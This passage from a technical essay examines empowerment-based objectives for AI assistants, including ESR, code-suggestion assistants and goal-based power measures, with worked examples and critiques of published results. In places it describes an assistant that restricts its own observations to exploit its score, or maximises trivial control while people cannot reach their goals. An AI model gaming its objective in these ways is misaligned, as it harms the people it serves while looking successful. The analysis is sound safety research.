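To estimate these quantities, ESR trains neural networks on a matching task. From past play, the program takes a batch of moments, each paired with a state that really did follow. One network converts the moment (the state, the assistant's action and the person's action) into a list of numbers φ, and another converts each later state into a list ψ. Training adjusts the networks until the product φ·ψ is high for true pairs and low for mismatched ones. A third network, φ′, learns the same task without the person's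 action. When training has converged,

φ·ψ − φ′·ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)] + constant

The ratio measures how much more likely the later state was, given what the person did. Its average logarithm is the mutual information, and the constant doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. The assistant receives this difference as a reward and learns by trial and error to increase it.

Suppose a person in a corridor steps left or right equally often. Nine times in ten, they finish at the end they stepped towards, and the logarithm is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. When they finish at the other end, it is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits, the same as for the unreliable light switch.

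This method doesn't require anyone to list the states, but the modelling choices from the earlier sections remain. The network that produces ψ is a state abstraction, because two later states with the same numbers count as one. Which states it merges depends on its input and on how many numbers it produces. If the input is a picture, a call to a relative hardly shows, whereas each level of a lamp changes the brightness of the whole image. The assistants in the study used 100 numbers, which the researchers cut to three for one illustration.

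The training data matter more than either of these. The matching task rewards the network for distinctions that help it pair up moments from past play, so kinds of outcome that rarely occurred have little effect on what it learns, and options the person never used do not appear at all.

ESR collects its data while the person and the current version of the assistant act together. If an early version kept the front door blocked, the later data would contain no trips outside, and so no evidence that the door was worth clearing. This is an inference from how the method works. The study did not test it, but does warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the score.

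### Blocks and kitchens

The first test of ESR used a version of Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR and the earlier method reached about the same reward, but ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did clearly better, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that infer the person's goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

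The second test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for finished dishes. The assistant's partner was a program that imitated recorded human play. The study reports these average scores for three kitchens:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
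| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The random assistant is a weak baseline, but the variance-based method still fell far below it in the cramped room. In one recorded game, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A cook trying to finish dishes quickly might have gone to the fuller pot. The researchers interpret this as following the partner's lead, which fits an objective that rewards the assistant when its partner's actions have an effect.

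The study included no real people, and the assistant needed to observe its partner's actions directly. The assistant's score could reflect only what was visible in the picture of the kitchen and what the imitated cook usually did.

### Text as the state

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the ESR estimator to text. It measures how much control a language model has over its own environment, and suggests using the score to assess models without writing tasks for them. The score doesn't measure a person's options, and no assistant uses it to choose actions, but the method shows how a text-based assistant could represent the world.

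The state is a written description of a puzzle or the text of a web page, and an action is what the model writes in response. An existing embedding model, trained to give similar texts similar numbers, converts each text into a list of numbers, which a small trainable network reduces to 32. The embedding model's earlier training on unrelated text therefore shapes which states count as similar.

In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates came close to values that Song and colleagues calculated by counting outcomes. The estimates also changed in sensible ways when the model changed. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

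The results from WebArena, a set of imitation websites with tasks to complete, are weaker than they first appear. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four kinds of website, but each correlation covers only three models, all since superseded. On the Reddit-style site, OpenAI's o3 completed the most tasks (17%, against 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini) but had the lowest empowerment (0.39 bits, against 0.71 and 0.42). The reward that Song and colleagues used is higher for quicker solutions, and GPT-4o scored highest on it.

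Song and colleagues also had a small language model reword every state description while leaving everything else unchanged, so that "agent at (2, 3)" might become a sentence about an agent resting comfortably at that position. The true mutual information should stay the same, since the wording is random and reveals nothing about the action. But the estimate from direct counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011 in the grid, and from 0.295 to 0.082 in the Tower of Hanoi. Counting treats every new sentence as a new state. When a state occurs only once in the data, it has only one recorded action, so the action seems to carry no information.

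Song and colleagues' claim that their own estimator is robust to such rewording is convincing for one of the two tasks. In the grid, the estimate was 0.149 bits before rewording and 0.155 after. In the Tower of Hanoi, its average fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025, a loss of 89%, compared with 72% for direct counting. They also report a typical error of 0.127 bits for the reworded puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with an average estimate 0.27 bits below the true value, unless the two figures weight the states differently.

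### Writing code with a person

Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant that suggests the next piece of a program as a person types. The state is the text of the program so far. The person can accept or reject a suggestion and then add text, or finish. The horizon is a single action, because the method sets the discount factor to zero.

The substitute for capacity is the unpredictability of the person's next piece of text. Ellis and colleagues derive it from effective empowerment:

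I(next text; later program) = H(next text) − H(next text | later program) ≤ H(next text)

The entropy on the right is large when the person could plausibly write many different things. The estimate comes from a single example and equals −log₂ of the probability that a language model gives to the text that actually followed. The training procedure cuts an existing program at a random point, finds the longest continuation whose estimated entropy stays under a threshold η, and teaches the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation. The assistant is meant to write the obvious parts and stop where the person has a real decision to make.

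The first inequality is an equality in this set-up. People in the model can only add text, so the later program always contains what they have just written, and the second term is zero. Every unpredictable word therefore counts as control, whatever it does in the program. If a programmer is equally likely to use any of four names for a variable, the name is worth 2 bits, while a choice between two equally likely algorithms is worth 1 bit. The name counts for more than the algorithm for the same reason that the lamp outweighed the door.

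The threshold determines how much the assistant decides for the person. In the simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, so the assistant learned continuations with a probability above 80% and would stop before choosing either the algorithm or the variable name. For their study with people, they set η to 4 because participants in a pilot preferred that. This lowers the limit to a probability of one in 16, so a continuation could include both choices, which have a combined probability of one in eight (3 bits).

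The training data came from 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with one attempted solution by Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google. The assistant therefore learned to respect the decisions of another language model rather than those of a person. The model that estimated the probabilities was given the code but not the question, so a step that was obvious from the question might still count as a decision.

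Ellis and colleagues tested three assistant models on 554 problems, using two simulated programmers. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. Their summary gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant that learned to copy the programmer's next words, but the published results match that figure for only one combination of models (28.2% against 9.7%). Across all three assistants, the average improvement over the same baseline is about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other.

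In the study with people, 18 programmers each worked on one of two problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the trained assistant, and the other was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The programmers accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's. They later deleted about 10 characters per accepted suggestion from the trained assistant, compared with 13 from the untrained model.

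The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked a quieter assistant. Comparing it with one that made equally short and infrequent suggestions at arbitrary points would have tested whether people valued its stopping at decisions. The results cover preferences, acceptance and deletions, but not whether people solved more problems.

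Because the state is text, two programs that behave identically but are written differently count as different outcomes, and a one-character error that breaks the program counts as a tiny change. The score doesn't measure whether programmers understand the code they accepted or could write it themselves a year later.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that such omissions matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were losing control over their own judgements and actions. It found that severe cases were rare in percentage terms but estimated that, given the scale of use, thousands of potentially disempowering conversations take place every day. It did not measure channel capacity. It describes people who come out of such conversations better off as having more clarity, confidence and capacity to act from their own values, and it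 recommends following them over several sessions because effects may accumulate. None of the assistants above has a state that records these qualities, or a horizon longer than one session.

### The choices side by side

| System | State | Actions counted | Horizon | Computed in place of capacity | Examples of what the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, grid | Positions of person and blocks | Steps to free squares | Fixed | Logarithm of the number of simulated final states | Anything other than location |
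| Du and colleagues, lander | Final position of the craft | Thruster settings, whoever chooses them | Fixed | Variance of final positions | Whether the pilot is in control |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | State of the shared environment | The leader's usual behaviour | n steps, or one | Number of reachable states, or entropy | The difference between choice and chance |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Grid or kitchen image, as a network encodes it | The person's usual behaviour | Random, mostly near | Learned estimate of effective empowerment | Options the person doesn't use |
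| Song and colleagues (the model's own empowerment) | Text, as an embedding model encodes it | What the model writes | Random, mostly near | Learned estimate of effective empowerment | Influence on other people's beliefs |
| Ellis and colleagues | Text of the program | The next piece of text | One action | Improbability of that text under a language model | What the program does, and whether the person understands it |

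ESR and the assistant from Ellis and colleagues are both based on how people, or models standing in for them, actually behave, so Heitzig and Potham's objection that capacity ignores people's mistakes applies less to them. But as with any score based on actual behaviour, people's habits determine which options count.

None of these studies changed only what counted as a state while keeping the assistant, the person and the task the same. Du and colleagues came close, but they changed the formula rather than the description of the world. In the same grid, they replaced the count of final states with variance, which left the success rate almost unchanged but added 40% to 68% to the person's steps. The ESR study removed the assistant's action from the networks' input and, separately, made the assistant ignore future rewards; both changes hurt performance. Song and colleagues changed only the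 wording of the description, and they did not use the result to help anyone. Klyubin and colleagues' agent behaved differently once it could sense the pushable box, but it was maximising its own empowerment.

Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of the reported success is due to empowerment and how much to a well-chosen state description. Each assistant helped with goals of the same kind as its states: squares in the grid, dishes in the kitchen, text in the editor. The results show that the approach can work when the state description suits the task, but not how well it would work under another, equally sensible description. The arithmetic of the flat gives reason to expect large differences in some cases.

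Researchers could run this experiment without much difficulty. They could add a panel of coloured lights to the *Overcooked* kitchen, have the simulated cook switch them at random when idle, and train one ESR assistant on images that show the panel and another on images that hide it. If both assistants helped equally well with the cooking, that would be good evidence that the choice of state matters less in practice than the worked examples imply. If the assistant trained with the panel visible neglected the dishes to keep the cook near the lights, ESR's earlier success would be partly due to testing it in a kitchen where the cook had nothing to do but cook.

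## Control that serves no goal a person has

A panel of coloured lights, like the lamp in the flat, would give a person control over something they have no use for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in some environments, an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses this kind of control even when it leaves the person unable to get anything they might want. Their proof compares empowerment with the person's chances of attaining a goal, and connects the two through a third quantity, goal revelation.

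### What events reveal about a goal

Suppose that a person has one of N possible goals, each equally likely as far as anyone else knows. An observer watches the whole trajectory and then infers what they can about the goal. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns on average:

I(G; ξ | s) = H(G) − H(G | ξ, s)

Here G is the goal, ξ is the trajectory, and s is the starting state. The observer can learn at most log₂ N bits, because that is all there is to know.

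The person in the flat might have one of four goals for the five steps: to open the door, make the call, do both or do neither. In DOOR, a person with a fixed plan for each goal produces a different result each time, so the observer learns 2 bits about the goal. In LAMP, if the person leaves the lamp alone, nothing happens whatever their goal is, so the observer learns nothing about it.

Revelation can be high even when people don't get what they want. The person in LAMP could set the lamp to a different level for each goal. The observer would then learn 2 bits about the goal, but the person would still be stuck indoors.

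### From attainment to empowerment

The central result is a chain of three inequalities:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

B is computed from how reliably the person could attain each goal, and it is a lower bound on goal revelation. Goal revelation can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry into the trajectory. That information can't exceed empowerment, E, which is defined here over whole trajectories and allows the person to respond to events.

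The first inequality comes from a guessing game. The possible goals exclude one another, so the observer can guess the goal by checking which one the person attained. If people attain their goal 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain such a good guesser can be. To correct the observer's guess, somebody would have to say whether it was wrong and, if so, which of the other N − 1 goals was the real one. With an error rate of e, this takes at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) bits, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The floor is what remains of log₂ N:

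B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

With four goals, the floor is 1.37 bits if people succeed 90% of the time and 0.21 bits if they succeed half the time. It is zero if they succeed 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, or less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the success rate from individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of how reliably a person could attain the goals on a list. Some versions of that measure understate the rate, which makes the floor lower but still valid.

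The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. Its right-hand side is the directed information for the person's actual behaviour, which exceeds revelation when actions vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. Someone in LAMP who sets the lamp to a random level at every step generates 20 bits in five steps, none of which are about whether the person wanted to go out.

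The proof of this step uses a result by James Massey for channels with feedback, instead of the ordinary data-processing inequality, because people also react to events. The last inequality holds because capacity is a maximum over all ways of behaving, including the person's actual behaviour.

These are the values for the flat, with the lamp at 16 levels and a person who follows a fixed plan for each goal and ignores the lamp:

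| | LAMP | DOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from attainment | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Information carried by actions | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Empowerment (whole trajectories) | 20 bits | 3.32 bits |

A person who can attain each of four mutually exclusive goals 90% of the time must have at least 1.37 bits of empowerment. A lower score therefore means they can't attain each goal that reliably, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that they can, as LAMP shows.

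Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model, did the derivations and drafted the text, and that they used other model instances to look for errors. The steps above use standard inequalities, and anyone can check the next example by counting.

### The board of switches

The example has a central hall, four rooms and a board of seven on-off switches. The person starts in the hall and has three steps. At each step they can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. Each of the four possible goals is to enter a particular room, and none involves the switches. The robot must choose between two arrangements. In BOARD, the switches work but all the rooms are shut. In ROOMS, the person can enter any room and then stays there, but the switches are stuck.

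In BOARD, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip one of seven switches or change nothing. Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. In ROOMS, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay in the hall throughout. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, so empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses BOARD over ROOMS, even though the person can achieve every goal in ROOMS and none in BOARD.

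BOARD also has more empowerment than ROOMS under the original definition, which counts only final states. BOARD has 64 outcomes (6 bits) and ROOMS has five (2.32 bits). When whole trajectories are counted, with four rooms and three steps, BOARD needs only two switches to have more trajectories than ROOMS (27 compared with 13). In general, over T steps, BOARD with m switches has T log₂(m + 1) bits and ROOMS with N rooms has log₂(NT + 1), so the gap can grow without limit.

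An assistant that scored actual behaviour would do better here. People who head straight for their room generate 2 bits in ROOMS and none in BOARD, where they push at shut doors and never touch a switch. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* claims this kind of advantage for effective empowerment, which it argues helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. But the advantage can easily disappear, because someone who finds every room shut may well start playing with the switches. If they flip a random switch on one step in ten, their actions generate 2.25 bits over three steps, and BOARD again scores higher than ROOMS.

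Research on robots suggests that learning programs find trivial control of this kind. In skill discovery, a robot learns a set of behaviours without being given a task, by maximising the mutual information between a skill's label and the state that follows. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that a simulated walking robot can reach the maximum by setting its joints at slightly different angles for each skill, without going anywhere. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) says that such methods often learn "static" skills. These robots increase their own control, not a person's, but an assistant with a similar objective could raise its score in the same easy way.

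The evidence for empowerment comes from settings where nearly every state is worth something to somebody. When Song and colleagues made their grid and their Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by adding boxes or disks, the language model's effective empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and its average reward fell too. But they drew the goals at random from the free squares and the possible arrangements of disks. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* similarly assumes that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over states. On the board, that would mean the person cares mostly about the switches, because the switches can form 128 patterns and the person can be in only five places.

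### Leaving the switches out

BOARD scores higher than ROOMS only if the designer includes the switches in the state. This result is not in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their construction. Suppose the state records only where the person is. In BOARD, the person stays in the hall whatever they do, so there is only one trajectory and the score falls from 9 bits to 0. In ROOMS, the switches never move, so the score stays at 3.70 bits and ROOMS now ranks higher.

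| What the state records | BOARD | ROOMS | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and seven switches | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | BOARD |
| Location and two switches | 4.75 bits | 3.70 bits | BOARD |
| Location and one switch | 3 bits | 3.70 bits | ROOMS |
| Location only | 0 bits | 3.70 bits | ROOMS |
| Seven switches only | 9 bits | 0 bits | BOARD |

The person, the robot and the building are the same in every row. A defender of empowerment could reasonably blame the first description rather than the measure, since a sensible designer would have left the switches out. I think that is right for this building, but the designer would again need to know what people want. If one of the switches called a nurse, leaving it out of the description would remove the assistant's only reason to keep it working.

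### Rewired commands

Changing the state can't fix every fault. Suppose the phone in the flat has four speed-dial buttons, for a sister, a doctor, a taxi and a neighbour, and someone rewires it so that each button calls the next number on the list. The four buttons still lead to four different calls, so the phone's capacity remains 2 bits. Rewiring only reorders the channel's probabilities, and like renaming the states, this doesn't change capacity.

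Merging outcomes doesn't distinguish the phones either. If the model records only whether the doctor received a call, both phones score 1 bit, and the same argument applies to any other grouping of calls. The phones could score differently if the model's state recorded whether each call reached the person the caller meant, but then the model would already contain the caller's goal.

Goal revelation can also stay high when a person cannot attain their goal. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a person has one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. Otherwise the attempt ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal fully when the attempt succeeds and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If each successful attempt instead produced the other goal's result, the observer would still learn 0.9 bits, because someone who got the first result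 must have wanted the second. But the chance of attaining either goal would fall from 0.9 to 0, and the floor would fall from 0.53 bits to 0.

How serious this is depends on whether people can learn the new wiring. Someone who works out the pattern on the phone can press the button before the one they want, and loses very little. Capacity gives the right answer for that person, but the wrong one for someone who needs a doctor at once or can no longer learn new habits.

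Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, raise the same problem with a keyboard. Randomly rearranging the keys preserves the information that passes from keypress to typed character, since each key still produces one character, but the keyboard becomes much harder to use. They wanted to train interfaces that read signals such as eye movements or hand gestures, without knowing what the user was trying to do. Their remedy adds a second term, which measures how consistently the user's commands depend on the situation:

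I(x; s) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′))

where x is the command, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. They assume that an unintuitive interface makes people's commands noisier, which lowers the first term.

However, their formula doesn't penalise noise in the keyboard example. If the key pressed can be inferred exactly from the next state, noise lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, and the total is the entropy of the keypresses. On a device with two buttons, a practised user who needs the left one three times in four could score 0.81 bits, while a confused user pressing at random would score 1 bit. Reddy and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. Noise in the commands can lower an interface's score only where the command can't be inferred with certainty from the next state.

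In practice the method worked better than this suggests. Twelve people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated, and the program searched for the angle with the highest score. People reached their targets faster with the angles it found than with random ones, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how well they did. However, the search tended to settle on either an ordinary mouse or one rotated by 180 degrees. Users could handle the reversed mouse by doing the opposite of what they normally did, and one user found 90 degrees the hardest. So the search tended to avoid rotations that confused people, but the score was not a reliable way to tell an ordinary mouse from a reversed one.

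The horizon also mattered. In one set of earlier *Lunar Lander* records, the score was negatively correlated with performance when calculated over a single step, because a copilot that prevented crashes often ignored the pilot. The correlation was positive when the score was calculated through to the end of the game. Reddy and colleagues regard the need to know this timescale as the main limit on how general their method is.

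Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would measure attainment directly. This requires no assumption about noisy commands, but it does require a model of what the person does to pursue each goal. If the person in that model has already learned the new wiring, attainment is perfect on both phones, so they get the same score on this measure too.

They also derive a second floor for goals that overlap, which a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. It compares how often people attain the goal they were pursuing with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random:

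I(G; ξ | s) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the first rate and q is the second. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer the measure as a way to monitor how much power users retain, but the number alone could mislead. In their two-goal example, q is 0.45 with either wiring, while p is 0.9 for the working interface and 0 for the swapped one. The floor is 0.65 bits for the working interface and 0.86 bits for the swapped one, which never gives people what they want. A company would have to check whether p is above or below q, as the paper notes, and would need to know what each user wanted. They also warn against training a system on this measure, since that would corrupt the measurement.

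### Agreement in random environments

The board and the swapped results are extreme cases, built to separate the measures. For less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the 1,000 random 50-state environments in which they had compared capacity with actual behaviour. The simulated person pursues each goal in a fixed way, so the earlier figures for actual behaviour are also the figures for goal revelation.

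The chain held in all 50,000 states. The floor averaged 0.274 bits, compared with 0.497 for revelation and 0.585 for capacity. An observer would need 2.32 bits to identify one of five goals with certainty, so most of the information about the goal stayed hidden. Chance accounted for 1.69 bits of the shortfall, because different actions often led to the same outcome. The other 0.14 bits were lost because, in a third of states, some goals shared a best action and no observer could tell them apart. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal.

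Revelation and the floor picked the same best state in 41.8% of environments, compared with 57.8% for capacity and revelation. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this level of agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. When the floor and revelation disagreed, the difference was usually small. The floor's choice ranked on average at the 96.4th percentile for revelation. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. The rank correlation between capacity and revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

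According to the paper, these environments favour agreement between the measures because they contain no rewiring and nothing like the board of switches. Adding either one could reduce agreement between the measures it affects to zero. The simulation therefore gives no estimate of how often an assistant in a real home would face a choice like the one between BOARD and ROOMS. That would depend on how much of the home a person can control but doesn't care about, and how much of that the designer included in the model.

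The proofs also assume that the person, the robot and the observer all see the full state, and that the person pursues one goal throughout a window of fixed length. A goal counts only if events within that window can settle whether the person has attained it, so "never go into debt" would not count if it covered a whole life. The proofs also assume a list of goals given in advance. If the list named four switches to turn on instead of four rooms to enter, BOARD would let the person attain every goal and ROOMS none. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

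## Replacing states with a list of possible goals

The lamp and the board of switches score highly because capacity counts states, whether or not anybody wants them. An assistant could instead count the goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed such a measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and their 2026 paper revises it. Their measure is the most developed alternative to capacity. The assistant does not have to know which goal a person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

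### How individual power works

A goal, in this measure, is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted. "The front door is open" is the set of all states with an open door, whatever the lamp is doing. The attainment capability C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person who starts in state s and pursues goal g will reach it:

C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ × E[C(s′, g)]

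Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over what may happen next, and γ is the discount factor. If events end before the person reaches the goal, the capability is 0. With γ = 0.9, someone who can always open the door in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or 0.73. If they fail one time in five, their capability is 0.58.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

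I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Without discounting, a person who can attain any of k goals for certain, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which penalises unreliable options. For example, a person who can choose between two goals, and attain either for certain, has 1 bit. If each choice instead leads to one of two goals of its own, decided by a coin toss, the person can attain any of four goals with probability ½. With ζ = 2 the sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, although capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

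Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from axioms, conditions they think any such measure should meet. The axioms for capability require, among other things, that capability is zero only if the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it rises when the prospects at the next step improve. Many formulas meet these conditions. Heitzig and Potham take the simplest and call this a pragmatic choice.

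Seven further axioms determine the formula for power almost completely. The first four require that power does not depend on what the goals are about, that it rises with every capability, that a goal equally attainable in two states does not affect which of them ranks higher, and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Any measure that meets these four depends on a sum with one term per goal. Under the fifth axiom, moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each term must grow faster than the capability. The sixth requires that discounting every capability by the same factor does not change the ranking of states, so each term must be the capability C raised to a fixed exponent. The last requires power over two unrelated parts of life to add up. Without discounting, the chance of attaining both a goal in one part and a goal in the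 other is the product of the two chances, so the sums multiply, and taking the logarithm makes power additive.

The fifth axiom is open to dispute. Suppose someone can get to the shop 70% of the time and to the hospital 30% of the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If an assistant raised the first chance to 90% and lowered the second to 10%, the sum would rise to 0.82. The first axiom has wider consequences, because a measure that ignores what goals are about gives every goal on the list the same weight, as capacity does with states.

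Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 for reasons of symmetry. If one of k outcomes occurs at random whatever the person does, and each outcome is a goal, the person's power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of the power they would have with full control over the outcome. The symmetry is elegant but isn't evidence about how much people care about reliability.

### Allowing for mistakes

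The clearest gain over capacity is that the measure can take people's limitations into account. Suppose an assistant offers a menu of k options, each leading to a different outcome, and the person might want any of them. Heitzig and Potham model the person as Boltzmann-rational, a standard way to describe somebody who usually picks the best option but sometimes slips. The chance of picking the wanted option is

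e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how accurately the person chooses. A longer menu contains more goals but makes each one less likely to be attained. Putting this probability into the formula for power gives

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

which is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of getting the wanted one | Individual power | Capacity |
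|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 bits | 5.32 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

Capacity keeps rising as more options are added. Effective empowerment would rise just as fast here, because a person who picks the wrong option still determines what happens.

Limiting the menu is an improvement, but a person facing the recommended 19 options still gets the wrong one almost half the time. At the best menu length, the chance of success is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ unless β is very small, so setting ζ = 2 always puts it close to one half. For people to succeed nine times in ten, ζ would need to be about 7, and the assistant would then offer three options. The symmetry argument for ζ = 2 is irrelevant to which of these menus is more useful.

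Confirmation works in a similar way. A person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and says the wrong thing 10% of the time. Before the person speaks, the assistant fixes how many times it will ask "are you sure?". If the person fails to confirm at any point, the process starts again. Each answer takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the assistant obeys without asking, the person's capability for either goal is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. With one request for confirmation it rises to 0.964. With two it is 0.958, because the added delay and chances for mistakes reduce capability more than catching the remaining errors increases it. The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once.

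The same formula gives sensible answers for other error rates. At 1% the assistant obeys without asking, and at 30% it asks twice. At 50% it again obeys without asking, because the person's confirmations would be as random as the order. An assistant that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask at any error rate.

These results assume that the assistant has an accurate model of how people behave. If β is really 3 but the model sets it to 6, the assistant offers about 400 options and the person finds the right one less than 5% of the time. If the model sets β to 1, the assistant offers only two. Designers may also choose a model for reasons other than accuracy. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that the modelled person expects the worst action the robot has not ruled out. They say they chose this to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because people think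 this way.

### The flat with different goals

Counting goals instead of states removes a problem from earlier sections, where the score depended on how much detail the model recorded. Suppose the list contains "the lamp is on", "the lamp is off", "the front door is open" and "the person has made the call". Individual power is the same whether the model records the lamp at two levels or a thousand, because every level above zero satisfies the same goal. In the building with the switches, a list of four rooms makes ROOMS score higher than BOARD however many switches the model records.

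However, the designer now has to decide how finely to divide the goals. The next table applies individual power to the flat with a horizon of five steps, certain attainment and no discounting. Every row uses the same 64 states, which are the combinations of lamp, door and call. In DOOR, the lamp stays at a fixed level, so one lamp goal is already satisfied.

| Lamp goals | Other goals | LAMP | DOOR | Choice |
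|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of 16 levels | Door open; call made | 4 bits | 1.58 bits | LAMP |
| Off, dim, bright | Door open; call made | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | Tie |
| On, off | Door open; call made | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | DOOR |
| On, off | In touch with the outside, by door or phone | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie |

In the first row, LAMP allows the person to attain 16 goals. DOOR allows three: the open door, the call and whichever lamp goal already holds. Describing the lamp by two goals instead of 16 reverses the choice. Combining the door and the call into one broad goal then removes DOOR's advantage.

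Discounting also still affects the assistant's choice, because a goal that takes t steps contributes γ^(ζt) to the sum. With ζ = 2 and the third row's goals, the assistant chooses LAMP if γ is below about 0.79, because the lamp can change in one step, while the call takes two and the door takes three.

Suppose the goals exclude one another and together cover every final outcome, as Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025. If each attainable goal can be reached with certainty and there is no discounting, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. Treating all outcomes that satisfy the same goal as one state gives the same number of distinguishable outcomes, and therefore the same capacity. This kind of goal list is therefore a state abstraction, and the choice of list can reverse a ranking just as merging states can.

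Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix to their 2026 paper that having to specify a goal set can distort the measure, by mistake or through manipulation. One reason they give is that some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader.

When an assistant serves several people, these distortions also affect who appears to need help. Suppose two residents can do exactly the same things with their lamps, but the designer lists 16 lamp goals for one and two for the other. The first then has 4 bits of power and the second has 1. Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power favours those with little, so with ξ = 1, making one more goal attainable for the second resident reduces the rule's penalty about 45 times as much as doing so for the first.

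### Making every state a goal

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose making each possible state a goal instead of choosing goals separately. Nobody then has to decide whether "lamp on" is one goal or 15. But when attainment is certain and there is no discounting, LAMP scores 4 bits and DOOR 2, as they did under capacity, and the choice again depends on how finely the model describes the lamp.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham themselves argued against using single final states as goals. They considered such goals too specific for complex settings, and noted that the resulting list would work badly when somebody refined the world model. For instance, if a designer replaced the 16-level lamp with a 32-level one, LAMP would gain one bit. They do not answer this earlier objection in their appendix.

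Allowing every set of states to be a goal doesn't help either. The flat's 64 states form 2⁶⁴ sets, and a person can attain any set that contains at least one state they can reach. They can't attain 2⁴⁸ of the sets in LAMP and 2⁶⁰ in DOOR (counting the empty set), so LAMP scores almost exactly 64 bits and DOOR 63.91. The score still ranks arrangements by how many of the model's states a person can reach.

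The appendix also gives a shortcut for calculating the score when every state is a goal:
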